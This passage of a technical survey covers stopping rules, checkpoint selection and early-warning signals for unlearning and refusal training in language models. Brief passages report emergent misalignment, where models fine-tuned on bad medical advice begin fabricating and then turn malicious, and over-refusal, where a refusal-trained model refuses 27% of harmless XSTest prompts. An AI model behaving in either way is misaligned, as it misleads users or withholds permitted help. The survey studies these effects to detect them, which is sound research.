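Widely spaced checks also make it harder to tell afterwards when a change happened. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked models' internal representations during training, using between 76 and 206 checkpoints for most model sizes. It warns that wider spacing can shift the estimated low point of a collapse by a few hundred steps.

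If the model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any point between two checks, training stops half an interval late on average. Under gradient ascent, those extra steps can ruin the model. A developer can check more often or lower the learning rate, which spreads the same fall over more steps. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that a lower learning rate for MASC on TOFU slowed the run but left more checkpoints near the threshold to choose from.

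### When the metric never reaches the threshold

Suppose the metric in the steep run levels off at 0.12 instead of falling to zero. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 still work, but thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01 never end the run. The exact threshold matters near the plateau, even though the fall is steep. A threshold of 0.13 triggers at about step 114, but one of 0.11 never does.

This happened with the answer margins that Yin and colleagues measured. A threshold rule therefore needs a second condition, such as a maximum number of steps. The developer should record which condition ended the run, because a run that stopped at the maximum has not met its target.

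### How many prompts a check needs

A measured rate differs from the true one by chance. If $n$ independent prompts each bring out the behaviour with probability $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true rate of the behaviour is 0.2, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.057 with 50 prompts and 0.013 with 1,000. About 95% of measurements fall within 0.11 of the true rate with 50 prompts and within 0.025 with 1,000.

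Dividing the standard error by the metric's fall per step expresses the error in training steps. The logistic curve falls by $0.16/s$ per step where it passes 0.2. With 50 prompts, the standard error there is less than one step in the steep run and about seven steps in the gradual one.

Infrequent checks can magnify the error. At step 125 of the gradual run, the true rate is 0.27. With 50 prompts, the measured rate will be 0.20 or lower about one time in six, and a rule with a threshold of 0.20 will then stop 25 steps too early. With 1,000 prompts, this almost never happens. In the steep run, the rate drops from 0.92 at step 100 to almost zero at step 125, and 50 prompts are enough to distinguish the two.

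Some studies choose checkpoints on far fewer prompts. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), which tests the unlearning of narratives in several languages, chose its checkpoint using 15 responses, and MASC monitors 8 to 16 examples. If the measurement is a simple proportion, one changed response out of 15 moves it by almost 7 percentage points, and the standard error at a true rate of 0.2 is 0.10. After choosing the checkpoint, *Between Suppression and Collapse* generated answers to its full pool of prompts. This protects the reported result from chance variation in the small sample, but it can't recover a better checkpoint that the sample missed.

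Low thresholds require even more prompts. Suppose none of 50 prompts brings out the behaviour. Applied to the measured rate, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A model with a true rate of 0.058 would produce the same result 5% of the time, so 50 prompts can't establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05, even if the behaviour is completely gone. That takes at least 59 prompts, none of which brings out the behaviour. Sampling ten answers to each of five prompts is less informative than testing 50 different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

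More prompts don't reduce uncertainty in the threshold itself. For example, a threshold taken from a single retrained reference model includes the retraining noise that Yang and Yeung measured.

### More checks bring more false stops

Take the run that levels off at 0.12 again, with a threshold of 0.05 and 50 fresh prompts at every check. The rule should never trigger. But a model with a true rate of 0.12 shows the behaviour on two or fewer of 50 prompts about 5% of the time, and the rule counts that as a crossing. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false stop is

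$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Reusing the same 50 prompts makes the errors at different checks similar. This lowers the chance of a false stop during the run, but if the prompts are unrepresentative, the results will be misleading at every check.

Repeatedly looking at incoming results, which statisticians call "peeking", raises the chance of a false alarm. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a remedy long used in clinical trials. The tester decides in advance how many times to look, then applies the same critical value at each look, strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at the intended level. With five looks and an overall rate of 5%, the critical value for a two-sided test is about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. More looks allow an earlier stop but require a stricter value, and therefore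 more data.

Arviv and colleagues test finished models on a growing number of examples. Their approach works for deciding how many prompts to run on one checkpoint, because testing can end once we are confident which side of the threshold the score is on. Without a correction for checking the results repeatedly, about 60 prompts are enough to distinguish a true rate of 0.2 from a threshold of 0.1, but a true rate of 0.12 takes about 1,000. On Arviv and colleagues' leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the confidence interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%.

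During unlearning, the model changes between checks, so a developer can't pool the answers from different checkpoints. The simplest way to correct for repeated checks is to make each one stricter. To keep the overall chance of a false stop at 5% over 20 independent checks, each check can have only about a 0.26% chance of causing one.

#### Waiting for a second crossing

A stopping rule can also require the metric to be below the threshold at two checks in a row. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false stop over 20 checks from 64% to less than 5%.

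When damage comes quickly, waiting to confirm that the target metric has crossed its threshold can sacrifice much of the model's utility. In the invented run used to compare stopping rules, the metric first fell below 0.10 at step 80, where utility was 0.41. A rule that waited for confirmation and kept the latest model would have chosen step 100, where utility was 0.10. Saving the checkpoint from the first crossing avoids this loss, and waiting then only uses more computing time. Retesting that checkpoint on new prompts is better still, because it needs no further training.

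Another safeguard is to require a margin. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), which is about people screening research papers for relevance, proposes stopping only when the estimate is at least one margin of error away from the threshold. The paper's other rule draws a boundary around the threshold and gradually narrows it, and it never stops if the estimates keep falling on both sides. A developer whose metric hovers near the threshold may likewise find the test inconclusive.

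A margin can be too large. *TAME* (2026) studied programs that repeatedly edit a model's prompt and keep the edits that seem to raise its score. In a test with deliberately small samples, it compared acceptance rules over ten runs each. With no margin, a run accepted 12 edits on average, 45% of which brought no gain, and in seven runs some accepted prompt was more than 0.02 worse than an earlier one. With a margin of one standard error, no run had a drop that large, and the final gain was almost the same (0.034 compared with 0.037) from a third as many edits. A margin of two standard errors lowered the final gain by 0.02, and two of the ten runs accepted no edits. An unlearning rule with too wide a margin would also miss real changes, and training would overshoot because it would continue until the rule was met.

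### H2DF aims for a band

A model that has just passed a lower limit on forgetting and one that is far beyond it both satisfy that limit. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) gives each forgotten example a target range, with a lower and an upper limit, and builds that range into the loss.

Yao starts with texts that resemble the forget set but were not in the training data. The original model's NLL on them approximates how unexpected the forgotten texts should become. Each forgotten example $i$ gets a lower limit $a_i$ and an upper limit $b_i$ from texts of similar length, subject area and original NLL. For the MUSE news articles, $a_i$ is the median of the matched group and $b_i$ its 90th percentile. With $s_i$ for the example's current NLL, the loss is

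$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big[h(a_i - s_i) + \gamma\,h(s_i - b_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert\theta_{\text{LoRA}}\rVert^2, \qquad h(u) = \tau\log\big(1+e^{u/\tau}\big).$$

$B$ is the batch of forget examples. The first term penalises too little forgetting and the second too much, while the last keeps the LoRA weights small. Let $u$ be how far an example's NLL is below its lower limit and $v$ how far it is above its upper one, both in units of $\tau$ and negative on the other side of the limit. The net upward push on the NLL is then

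$$\sigma(u) - \gamma\,\sigma(v).$$

Yao illustrates the idea with an invented NLL band from 1.4 to 2.2. With the settings for the news articles, $\tau = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss pushes up the NLL of an answer at 0.4 with a strength of 0.98, almost as strongly as gradient ascent does. The push falls to 0.48 at the band's lower limit and reaches zero at about 1.9. At an NLL of 3.0, the loss pushes the NLL back down with a strength of 0.48. Margin Calibration has no such downward push.

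#### Choosing the checkpoint

The loss doesn't bring all examples into their bands at the same time, so Yao also needed a rule for choosing a checkpoint. For each saved checkpoint, the rule calculates the share $r_t$ of 200 validation examples whose NLL is still below the lower limit, then selects

$$t^* = \arg\min_t |r_t - 0.5|.$$

These results are for one seed on the news articles. "Lower limit only" means $\gamma = 0$, and "retain replay" adds occasional training on the retain set.

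| Version | Step | Forget NLL | Retain NLL | Below band | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 40 | 1.530 | 1.598 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Both limits | 50 | 1.800 | 1.852 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Lower limit only | 40 | 1.711 | 1.790 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Lower limit only | 50 | 2.107 | 2.171 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% |
| Both limits, with retain replay | 50 | 1.107 | 1.195 | 90.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

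With both limits, the rule chose step 40. Over the next ten steps, the share of examples past the band rose from 30% to 56%, and the retain NLL rose from 1.598 to 1.852. The upper limit clearly reduced overshoot but didn't eliminate it. Retain replay instead left nine in ten examples short of the band.

The rule selects the checkpoint closest to the goal of 50% even when none is close, so it never reports a failure. It selected steps 40, 50 and 50 for seeds 42, 43 and 44, but 93% of the examples for seed 43 were still below the lower limit at step 50, and the forget NLL was only 0.956. A developer could reject any checkpoint more than, say, 15 percentage points from the goal and then train for longer.

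The band controls how far the model moves but not what it forgets. On the full news data, H2DF raised the forget NLL from 0.576 to 1.557 and the retain NLL from 0.761 to 1.666, nearly the same increase. MUSE's score for knowledge of the retained articles fell from 54.1 to 38.7. SimNPO, which doesn't use a band, ended with 14.4% of the forgotten examples inside their bands, slightly more than H2DF's 13.1%.

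On TOFU, Yao used only a lower limit and added retain training at every tenth step. Over three seeds, the forget NLL averaged 1.528 and the retain NLL 1.165, about the same as GradDiff, which trains on the retain set at every step. Gradient ascent gave less predictable results, with a standard deviation in retain NLL of 0.190, about four times H2DF's 0.047.

#### Errors in the band itself

The limits are estimates too. Yao cites a standard bound for the share of texts below any given value. With $n$ calibration texts, the estimated share is within

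$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a matched group of 100 texts and 95% confidence, this is 0.14. The limit that Yao sets at the median could then really lie anywhere between the 36th and the 64th percentile. Yao therefore matches on broad categories, which keep the groups large.

A larger comparison group doesn't help if its texts differ in kind from the forgotten ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, measured how well a model's loss separates forgotten texts from texts it never trained on. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and they accepted scores from 0.45 to 0.55. On a set of book extracts, a Qwen model retrained without the forgotten texts scored 0.257 and would have failed. When they took the comparison extracts from the same pool of books as the forgotten ones, the same model scored 0.523.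 The first score partly reflected the difference between two groups of books.

### Spending evaluations where the metric changes

When the effect is abrupt, most evenly spaced checks fall on the flat parts of the curve, where they add little information. Adaptive search uses earlier results to choose where to measure next.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, used it to trace the trade-off between forgetting and damage. Their method leaves the weights alone and subtracts selected features from the model's internal activations as it runs. A strength $\alpha$ multiplies what it subtracts, so they could change the dose without retraining. The search for each seed went as follows:

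1. Test one strength that hardly changes the model and one that badly degrades it.
2. Look at each pair of neighbouring strengths tested so far. Give priority to pairs between which the probability of the forgotten answers passes through the range from 0.05 to 0.70, and among those choose the pair with the largest gap.
3. Test the geometric mean of the two strengths, $\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_{i+1}}$, which lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.
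4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no meaningful gap remains.

The same idea works for training steps, with ordinary midpoints. In the steep logistic run, suppose the developer has saved every checkpoint up to step 200 and starts by evaluating steps 0 and 200. Each later test is at the midpoint of the interval where the metric changes most. These tests are at step 100, where the metric is 0.92, steps 150 and 125, where it is almost zero, and then steps 112 (0.03), 106 (0.38) and 103 (0.73). After these eight evaluations, the points around the middle of the fall are three steps apart, whereas eight evenly spaced evaluations would be about 29 steps apart.

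Adaptive search can test only saved checkpoints. When Zehavi and colleagues trained a GradDiff model for comparison, its answers to the forget set collapsed within the first epoch, so every checkpoint saved at the end of an epoch came too late. They switched to training for a single epoch and saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, which gave about 40 checkpoints. They also rejected checkpoints as collapsed if their probability for the forgotten answers was below a tenth of a level derived from the retrained reference.

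Measurement error can also mislead the search. With 50 fresh prompts per test, the difference between two measured rates can have a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of 0.15 may be noise. Testing the existing checkpoints on more prompts is then more useful than testing another midpoint. The search may also miss damage that occurs after forgetting is complete, because it looks for gaps in the forget probability. A developer worried about a late collapse should also add evaluations between checkpoints with a large gap in utility.

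Zehavi and colleagues combined five seeds by interpolating each curve and averaging the retain probability at each forget probability, so the seeds were compared at equal levels of forgetting. Averaging at equal strengths would have been misleading if the curves had dropped steeply at different strengths, because the average of several steep curves can look like one gradual curve.

A simpler search is enough to find a single best strength. They first tried six values from 0 to 32 and scored each by the average probability of the answers the model should keep, minus that of the answers it should forget. They then used golden-section search, which repeatedly narrows the range of strengths around the best score, for up to eight more evaluations. This method is reliable only if the score has a single peak.

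### What a sensitivity report should contain

A sensitivity report gives the outcome for the chosen settings, such as the threshold, and for nearby values. For example, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) counts only layers where the forgotten knowledge has an effect above a threshold, and skips test examples that have no such layer. The paper tried six thresholds and chose 0.05, because 6 examples were skipped at both 0.03 and 0.05, but 14 were skipped at 0.10. However, the average number of layers counted still fell from 11.8 at 0.03 to 10.9 at 0.05, so only the number of skipped examples was stable.

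In H2DF, the choice of checkpoint depends on the 50% goal. If Yao had aimed for 40% of examples below the band, the rule would have selected step 50, which has a higher retain NLL, instead of step 40. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the share of examples below the band at both steps.

The report should include the checkpoints on either side of the chosen one, with the target metric, the damage and the number of prompts used to measure each. If the next checkpoint is much worse, the developer has little room for error in a repeat run. Results at neighbouring learning rates are useful for the same reason. Gulati and Wunder tested seven rates for gradient ascent with retain training and found four, from $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, where the average separation score looked like successful forgetting. At those four rates, average perplexity on retained text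 grew by factors ranging from 12.7 to 49 million.

Changes that remove nothing provide a baseline for setting the threshold. Gulati and Wunder expressed forgetting as a fraction of the rise in loss that retraining causes on the forgotten texts. Training again on all the data with a different seed barely changed this measure, but a routine update on 200 new texts moved it by 0.13 on one dataset. Their threshold of 0.50 is well above that, but with a threshold of 0.10 the update would have counted as unlearning.

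A report should give each seed's results separately, because even the sign of a side effect can change between seeds, as it did for Mistral's logic scores in preference training. At a learning rate of $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, Gulati and Wunder's averages over three seeds met their limits for forgetting and utility, but only one of the three models met both limits, and none passed the separation test. Gulati and Wunder therefore judge each model individually. A setting passes if all its seeds pass, fails if all fail, and is inconclusive otherwise.

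## Warning signs before the damage

Stopping rules based on forgetting or damage can trigger only once one of them is measurable. A leading indicator would change earlier, while the model is still worth keeping. Researchers have proposed several, but they tested most of them on training that adds an ability or behaviour.

### What makes a warning useful

If an indicator crosses its alarm level at step $t_a$ and the damage begins at step $t_d$, the lead time is $t_d - t_a$. It has to be long enough for a check to fall within it. If the lead time is 15 steps and the developer checks every 20, they see the alarm before the damage only three times out of four.

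An indicator can also give false alarms or miss damage. How much to trust an alarm depends on how common damage is. Suppose an indicator goes off in 90% of runs that end in damage and 20% of runs that don't. If one run in ten ends in damage, a third of the alarms are correct, but if half of the runs do, 82% of the alarms are correct.

The indicator also has to work on runs other than the ones used to find it, because searching a finished run for measurements that moved before the collapse will usually turn one up. If each of 20 unrelated measurements has a 10% chance of moving at the right time by accident, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

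### Critical slowing down

The best-known theory of early warnings comes from the study of tipping points in climate and ecology. It applies to a system that rests in a stable state, under small random disturbances, while something slowly weakens the force that holds it there. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the resting value, $k$ the strength of the restoring force (between 0 and 1), and $\varepsilon_t$ a random disturbance with variance $s^2$:

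$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each step removes a fraction $k$ of the distance, so a smaller $k$ means a slower recovery. Once the fluctuations have settled, $\mathrm{Var}(x) = (1-k)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + s^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{s^2}{1-(1-k)^2}.$$

The correlation between one reading and the next is $1-k$.

| Restoring force $k$ | Steps to halve a disturbance | Variance, with $s^2 = 1$ | Correlation between neighbouring readings |
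|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

Rising variance and rising correlation are therefore the classic warning signs. Both come from the same $k$ here, so seeing both is hardly stronger evidence than seeing one. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) similarly argues that the two signs aren't necessarily independent in larger systems, though they can have different causes there.

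#### Which transitions give a warning

An abrupt change can come with or without warning, as a ball in a bowl shows. If the bowl slowly flattens until it no longer holds the ball, the ball wobbles more and more widely before it rolls away. But a strong push can also knock the ball over the rim into another bowl while the sides are still steep, and in that case the earlier wobbling gives no warning.

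*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post by one of the researchers who brought this theory to language models, distinguishes two kinds of transition from physics. In a second-order transition, the bowl flattens, which gives a warning. In a first-order transition, the system jumps between two bowls that both stay steep, so early detection isn't possible. Some abrupt jumps do give warning, however. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes systems that jump irreversibly to another state because their old one loses its stability, and these slow down first. But it also shows that the signs may appear only very close to the jump, even when the mechanism is the same.

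The choice of measurement can also hide the warning. According to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), no single number gives warning in every system, because a quantity shows a slow recovery only if it depends on the part that is slowing down. A developer who tests only general knowledge could miss that a model is losing facts close to the forget set.

#### Why unlearning fits the theory badly

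Gradient ascent has no resting state that the model returns to after a disturbance. The flat stretch at the start of a run comes from a weak push. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect growing fluctuations before the abrupt drop.

Training runs are also short. Ten readings taken two steps apart take up most of a 25-step epoch. A developer who compares ten earlier readings with ten later ones, all independent, would need the later variance to be about 3.2 times the earlier one to show at the 5% level that variance has risen. Neighbouring readings are correlated, which makes the comparison even weaker.

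For gradient ascent, a small rise in a token's negative log-likelihood (NLL) may be a simpler warning. In the earlier case of a token with a single competitor, each step lowers the gap $z$ between their logits by $c(1-p)$. Because $1-p = 1/(1+e^z)$, $e^z + z$ falls by about $c$ at every step. It is 103.6 when $p$ is 0.99, 52.9 when $p$ is 0.98 and 1 when $p$ is 0.5, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.98 takes about as many steps as the fall from 0.98 to 0.5. In this idealised run, a rise in NLL from 0.01 to 0.02 means that about half the steps before the collapse have passed, although a test of correct answers would show no change. AdamW rescales the steps and would change the exact timing. The calculation also predicts only when the model forgets, which isn't necessarily when it loses other abilities.

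### Signals tested only on other kinds of training

#### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for a warning in how the losses on different examples move together. The developer picks a set of probe texts and records the model's loss on each one at regular intervals. Over a sliding window of recent readings, the program calculates the covariance between every pair of texts,

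$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of this matrix measure how strongly the losses fluctuate in each independent pattern. Hennick and Corlouer call the variance of the eigenvalues the spectral heat capacity. A companion measure, the participation ratio $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, estimates how many patterns are active.

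If the losses on four probe texts vary independently, each with variance 1, all four eigenvalues are 1, so the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the four losses rise and fall identically, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the heat capacity is 3 and the participation ratio is 1. The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the ability works. The calculation takes little compute because the model only has to score the probe texts.

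Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, through critical slowing down. They tested it in four settings:

- deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly
- the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern
- grokking, where a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data
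- emergent misalignment

According to the post, the signal worked in essentially all of these cases with no tuning. But the researchers already knew where nearly all the transitions were and checked whether the signal spiked before them, so the test could reveal missed transitions but not false alarms in runs without a transition. The post also doesn't report how many steps before each transition the signal spiked, so a developer can't tell whether the warning would arrive in time to act on it.

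A reader of the post asks in a comment whether one eigenvalue would also come to dominate when a model learns a skill gradually. This problem is worse in unlearning, which by design raises the loss on all the forget examples at once, so the losses on probe texts from the forget set would rise together even in a smooth run. Texts from the retain set would make better probes. According to the post, though, a badly chosen set can miss the change altogether. The number of readings in the window also matters. With 50 probe texts and ten readings, at least 41 of the 50 eigenvalues are zero whatever the model is doing, so the baseline has to come from an uneventful run rather than the ideal value of 0.

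#### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at a step, takes little extra compute to track because training already computes the gradient. Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied emergent misalignment with order parameters, quantities used in physics to distinguish the state before a transition from the state after it. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, they found that behaviour changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

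Part of that lead is lost because nobody can recognise a peak in the gradient norm until the norm has fallen. The signal also seems unreliable. In the runs by Rao and colleagues, changes in the norm didn't consistently match changes in behaviour, and the norm spiked when the training data switched between risky and safe answers. Changing the data mixture partway through a run is therefore likely to trigger an alarm by itself.

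Pre-training provides evidence from a much larger model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. The team looked for signs of sudden spikes in the training loss and found that the gradient norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. An automatic rule could act within ten steps, but a person reading a chart probably couldn't. The team instead dealt with many spikes by resuming from an earlier checkpoint and discarding the training since then. The discarded stretches contained 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase of the flagship's training and 35% in the second.

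#### Weight updates and side effects

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar eigenvalue analysis to the weight updates, looking for a gap between a few dominant directions of change and the rest. Changes in this gap preceded every grokking event, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and 1 of 24 without it. That is the best record of any signal here, though 24 successes in 24 runs are compatible with a true miss rate of almost 12%.

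*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a less clear pattern. The gap shrank 33-fold on one task and 43-fold on another, but this happened during the transition. The ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues showed none of the large spikes that the theory predicts for much larger models. On one task the transition took 800 steps and the checkpoints were 200 steps apart, which left only three to seven weight changes to analyse.

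One unwanted behaviour may also warn of another. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, it began to make things up before it became malicious. They estimated the gap at 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps at one checkpoint every two steps. The gap must be shorter for the more corrupted dataset described earlier, where malice was already rising by step 16. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* describes models trained on mixtures with 5% to 100% bad medical advice. At low percentages, the effect appeared in the models' internal activations but not in behavioural tests. Because these were finished models, the result shows that activations can be more sensitive than behavioural tests, but not that they change earlier in a training run.

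### Refusal probability on harmless prompts

Refusal training has a more direct candidate. A model may give a refusal a 10% probability and still answer, because the answer is more likely. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this hidden tendency by adding up the probabilities of a fixed set $S$ of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot":

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x).$$

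Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, for three epochs of about 164 steps each. During the early and middle parts of training, the probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%. In a larger test, the refusal probability rose sharply for both 300 ordinary prompts and the 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are safe. The finished model refused 27% of the XSTest prompts.

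Refusal probability can give advance warning if the model will use greedy decoding, which hides a refusal until it becomes the most probable reply. Lu and colleagues used this method. If users receive sampled answers instead, a refusal probability of 10% means that about one answer in ten is already a refusal. The measurement is still useful as a more sensitive test for existing damage, but it gives no advance warning.

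The rise on ordinary prompts may even have been a false alarm, since Lu and colleagues report that the model kept its general ability and answer quality. They didn't measure how many steps passed between the rise in probability and the first refusals, or whether a larger rise predicted more refusals. A developer could measure both from saved checkpoints, but would need to check that no phrase in $S$ is the beginning of another, or the sum would count some refusals twice.

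They also estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's output on another, using 25 prompts of each kind. The influence between harmful and dangerous-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable during training. A developer could therefore estimate this influence before training and monitor the harmless prompts that score highest.

Preference training has less to offer. Pollanen's roughness measure peaked near a change in logic scores that may itself be noise between seeds.

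### Conflict between forgetting and retaining

In unlearning, the gradients show whether the next step will do damage. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the NLL on the forget set and the retain set. A small weight change $\Delta w$ changes the two losses by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. If the two gradients point the same way, any small step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set.

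Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, turned this into a stopping rule. Suppose each step must raise the forget loss by at least $Q$ without raising the retain loss, and the step can be no longer than $R$. They prove that no such step exists, to a first approximation, exactly when

$$g_r \cdot g_f > \sqrt{\lVert g_r\rVert^2\lVert g_f\rVert^2 - \frac{Q^2\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{R^2}}.$$

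The condition is easier to read in terms of the angle $\alpha$ between the gradients. Let $q = Q/(R\lVert g_f\rVert)$ be the demanded rise as a share of the largest rise that a step of length $R$ could achieve. Damage is unavoidable when $\alpha$ is acute and $\sin\alpha < q$. With the paper's usual settings, $q$ is 0.5 when both gradients have length 1, so training should stop when the angle drops below 30°. A developer who demands less forgetting per step can continue at smaller angles.

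The researchers tested the stopping rule on a small image classifier over 25 epochs. The dot product of the gradients rose as unlearning went on, as a warning sign should. But the rule could end the run slightly after retained performance had begun to decline, so its lead time was zero or negative. The researchers attribute the delay to errors in the linear approximation and suggest stopping a small margin before the condition holds, but they didn't establish how large that margin should be.

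For language models, they compared only average dot products. On a version of TOFU, the average for Llama-2-7B was $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten answers and $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ when it didn't. This fits the idea that similar data are harder to separate, but it doesn't show when damage begins. In the TOFU run that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked step by step, a related dot product rose at the same time as the forgetting, not before it.

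Other studies suggest that conflict is too common to work as an alarm on its own. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) trained models to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and the forgetting and retaining objectives conflicted for every method when averaged over 100 steps. *AIM* (2026) found a conflict at the very first step of unlearning in a model that handles images and text, with an average cosine of about −0.12 between the two gradients. Individual readings are also noisy. In *CURE* (2026), which studied unlearning in a film-recommendation model based on Llama-2-7B, the direction of training switched frequently in the early steps. A developer using this signal should average it over several batches and watch for a change from its usual level.

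### Predicting damage before training starts

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) try to predict the damage from the data alone. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity grew on average 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also fell, by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

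For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they defined a damage ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{growth in perplexity on the evaluation set})}{\log(\text{growth in perplexity on the forget set})}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the forgetting was selective, and a ratio of 1 means it harmed performance on the evaluation set as much as on the target. The average growth figures above give ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

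Su and colleagues then trained a predictor on nine topics and tested it on the tenth. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained 71% of the variation in $\rho$ on the unseen topic, with a typical error of 0.075. The most useful inputs described how the two sets related, such as how close they were in meaning. The predictor is one of the few signals that researchers have tested on new data from actual unlearning. It estimates how much damage will occur and where, but not at which step, and it must be trained on the results of earlier unlearning runs. It may be most useful for choosing which retained topics to test often.

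### Drift from the original model

Perplexity on retained text can show small amounts of damage before answers become visibly worse. Gulati and Wunder allow it to rise by at most 10% over the starting checkpoint, or 0.095 NLL per token, on both the retain set and a separate test set. They also reject any run in which the loss on a batch exceeds 20, but that threshold is too high to give a warning, since it is almost double the NLL of guessing randomly among 32,000 tokens.

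They use the 10% limit to judge finished models, but Maharjan and Liu's earlier results show how it might work as an alarm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to forget Elon Musk, perplexity on the utility text rose by 26% in the first epoch and then grew almost tenfold in the second, so the alarm would have come one epoch before the collapse. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity passed the limit in the second epoch, when the model still retained most of what it was meant to forget, but the model hadn't collapsed by the third. One useful warning and one apparently false alarm can't establish an error rate, but they show why a breach of the limit is a better reason to slow down than to stop.

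Some kinds of unlearning show no warning sign in this measurement. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), utility dropped in the same epoch in which the answers to the forget questions collapsed, so there was no advance warning at a resolution of one epoch. Utility then quickly recovered, and a developer who stopped at the drop would have kept a worse model than one who continued a little longer.

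It may help to track the negative log-likelihood of ordinary words separately. *Learning What to Forget* distinguishes tokens that carry the forgotten fact from structural tokens, such as these ordinary words, which a model can't unlearn without performing worse on the retain set. If the negative log-likelihood of the structural tokens in a forgotten answer starts to climb, training is probably damaging the model's general language ability along with the fact. Nobody seems to have tested how early this rise appears.

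### A cautious procedure

No warning signal has a reliable record in behaviour removal, so it makes sense to use an alarm only to reduce the step size and to choose the checkpoint with an ordinary stopping rule. A false alarm then adds some computing time. If a false alarm ended the run instead, the unwanted behaviour would remain.

The first step, before training, is to collect test items near the boundary between what the model should lose and what it should keep. For refusal training, these are harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, scored by the probability that the model refuses. For unlearning, they are retained facts on the same topic as the forget set, scored by negative log-likelihood (NLL). These scores can change while the model's visible answers stay the same.

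The developer then needs to know how much the probe measurements vary when nothing is wrong. To estimate this, the developer can train a copy of the model for the same number of steps on only harmless or retained data and record the range of each measurement. An alarm level outside that range allows for ordinary fluctuation, but not for the extra false alarms that come from checking several signals many times.

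During the run, the developer saves checkpoints more often than they evaluate them, so they can later examine the model as it was between two evaluations. Each checkpoint should include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, because AdamW would otherwise restart with different step sizes. When a probe crosses its alarm level, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the crossing, lowers the learning rate and checks the model more often.

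In the invented run used to compare stopping rules, the developer saved no model between steps 60 and 80. If an alarm sounds soon after step 60, the developer could repeat those 20 steps at a quarter of the learning rate, so that the same change would take roughly 80 steps. Saving every tenth step would then give eight models instead of one. One of the eight may be good enough if most of the removal comes before most of the damage. If the two happen together, none will be, and the developer has to change the loss or the data.

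The checkpoint from before the alarm should stay on disk until the final model has passed every test, because lowering the learning rate doesn't undo existing damage.

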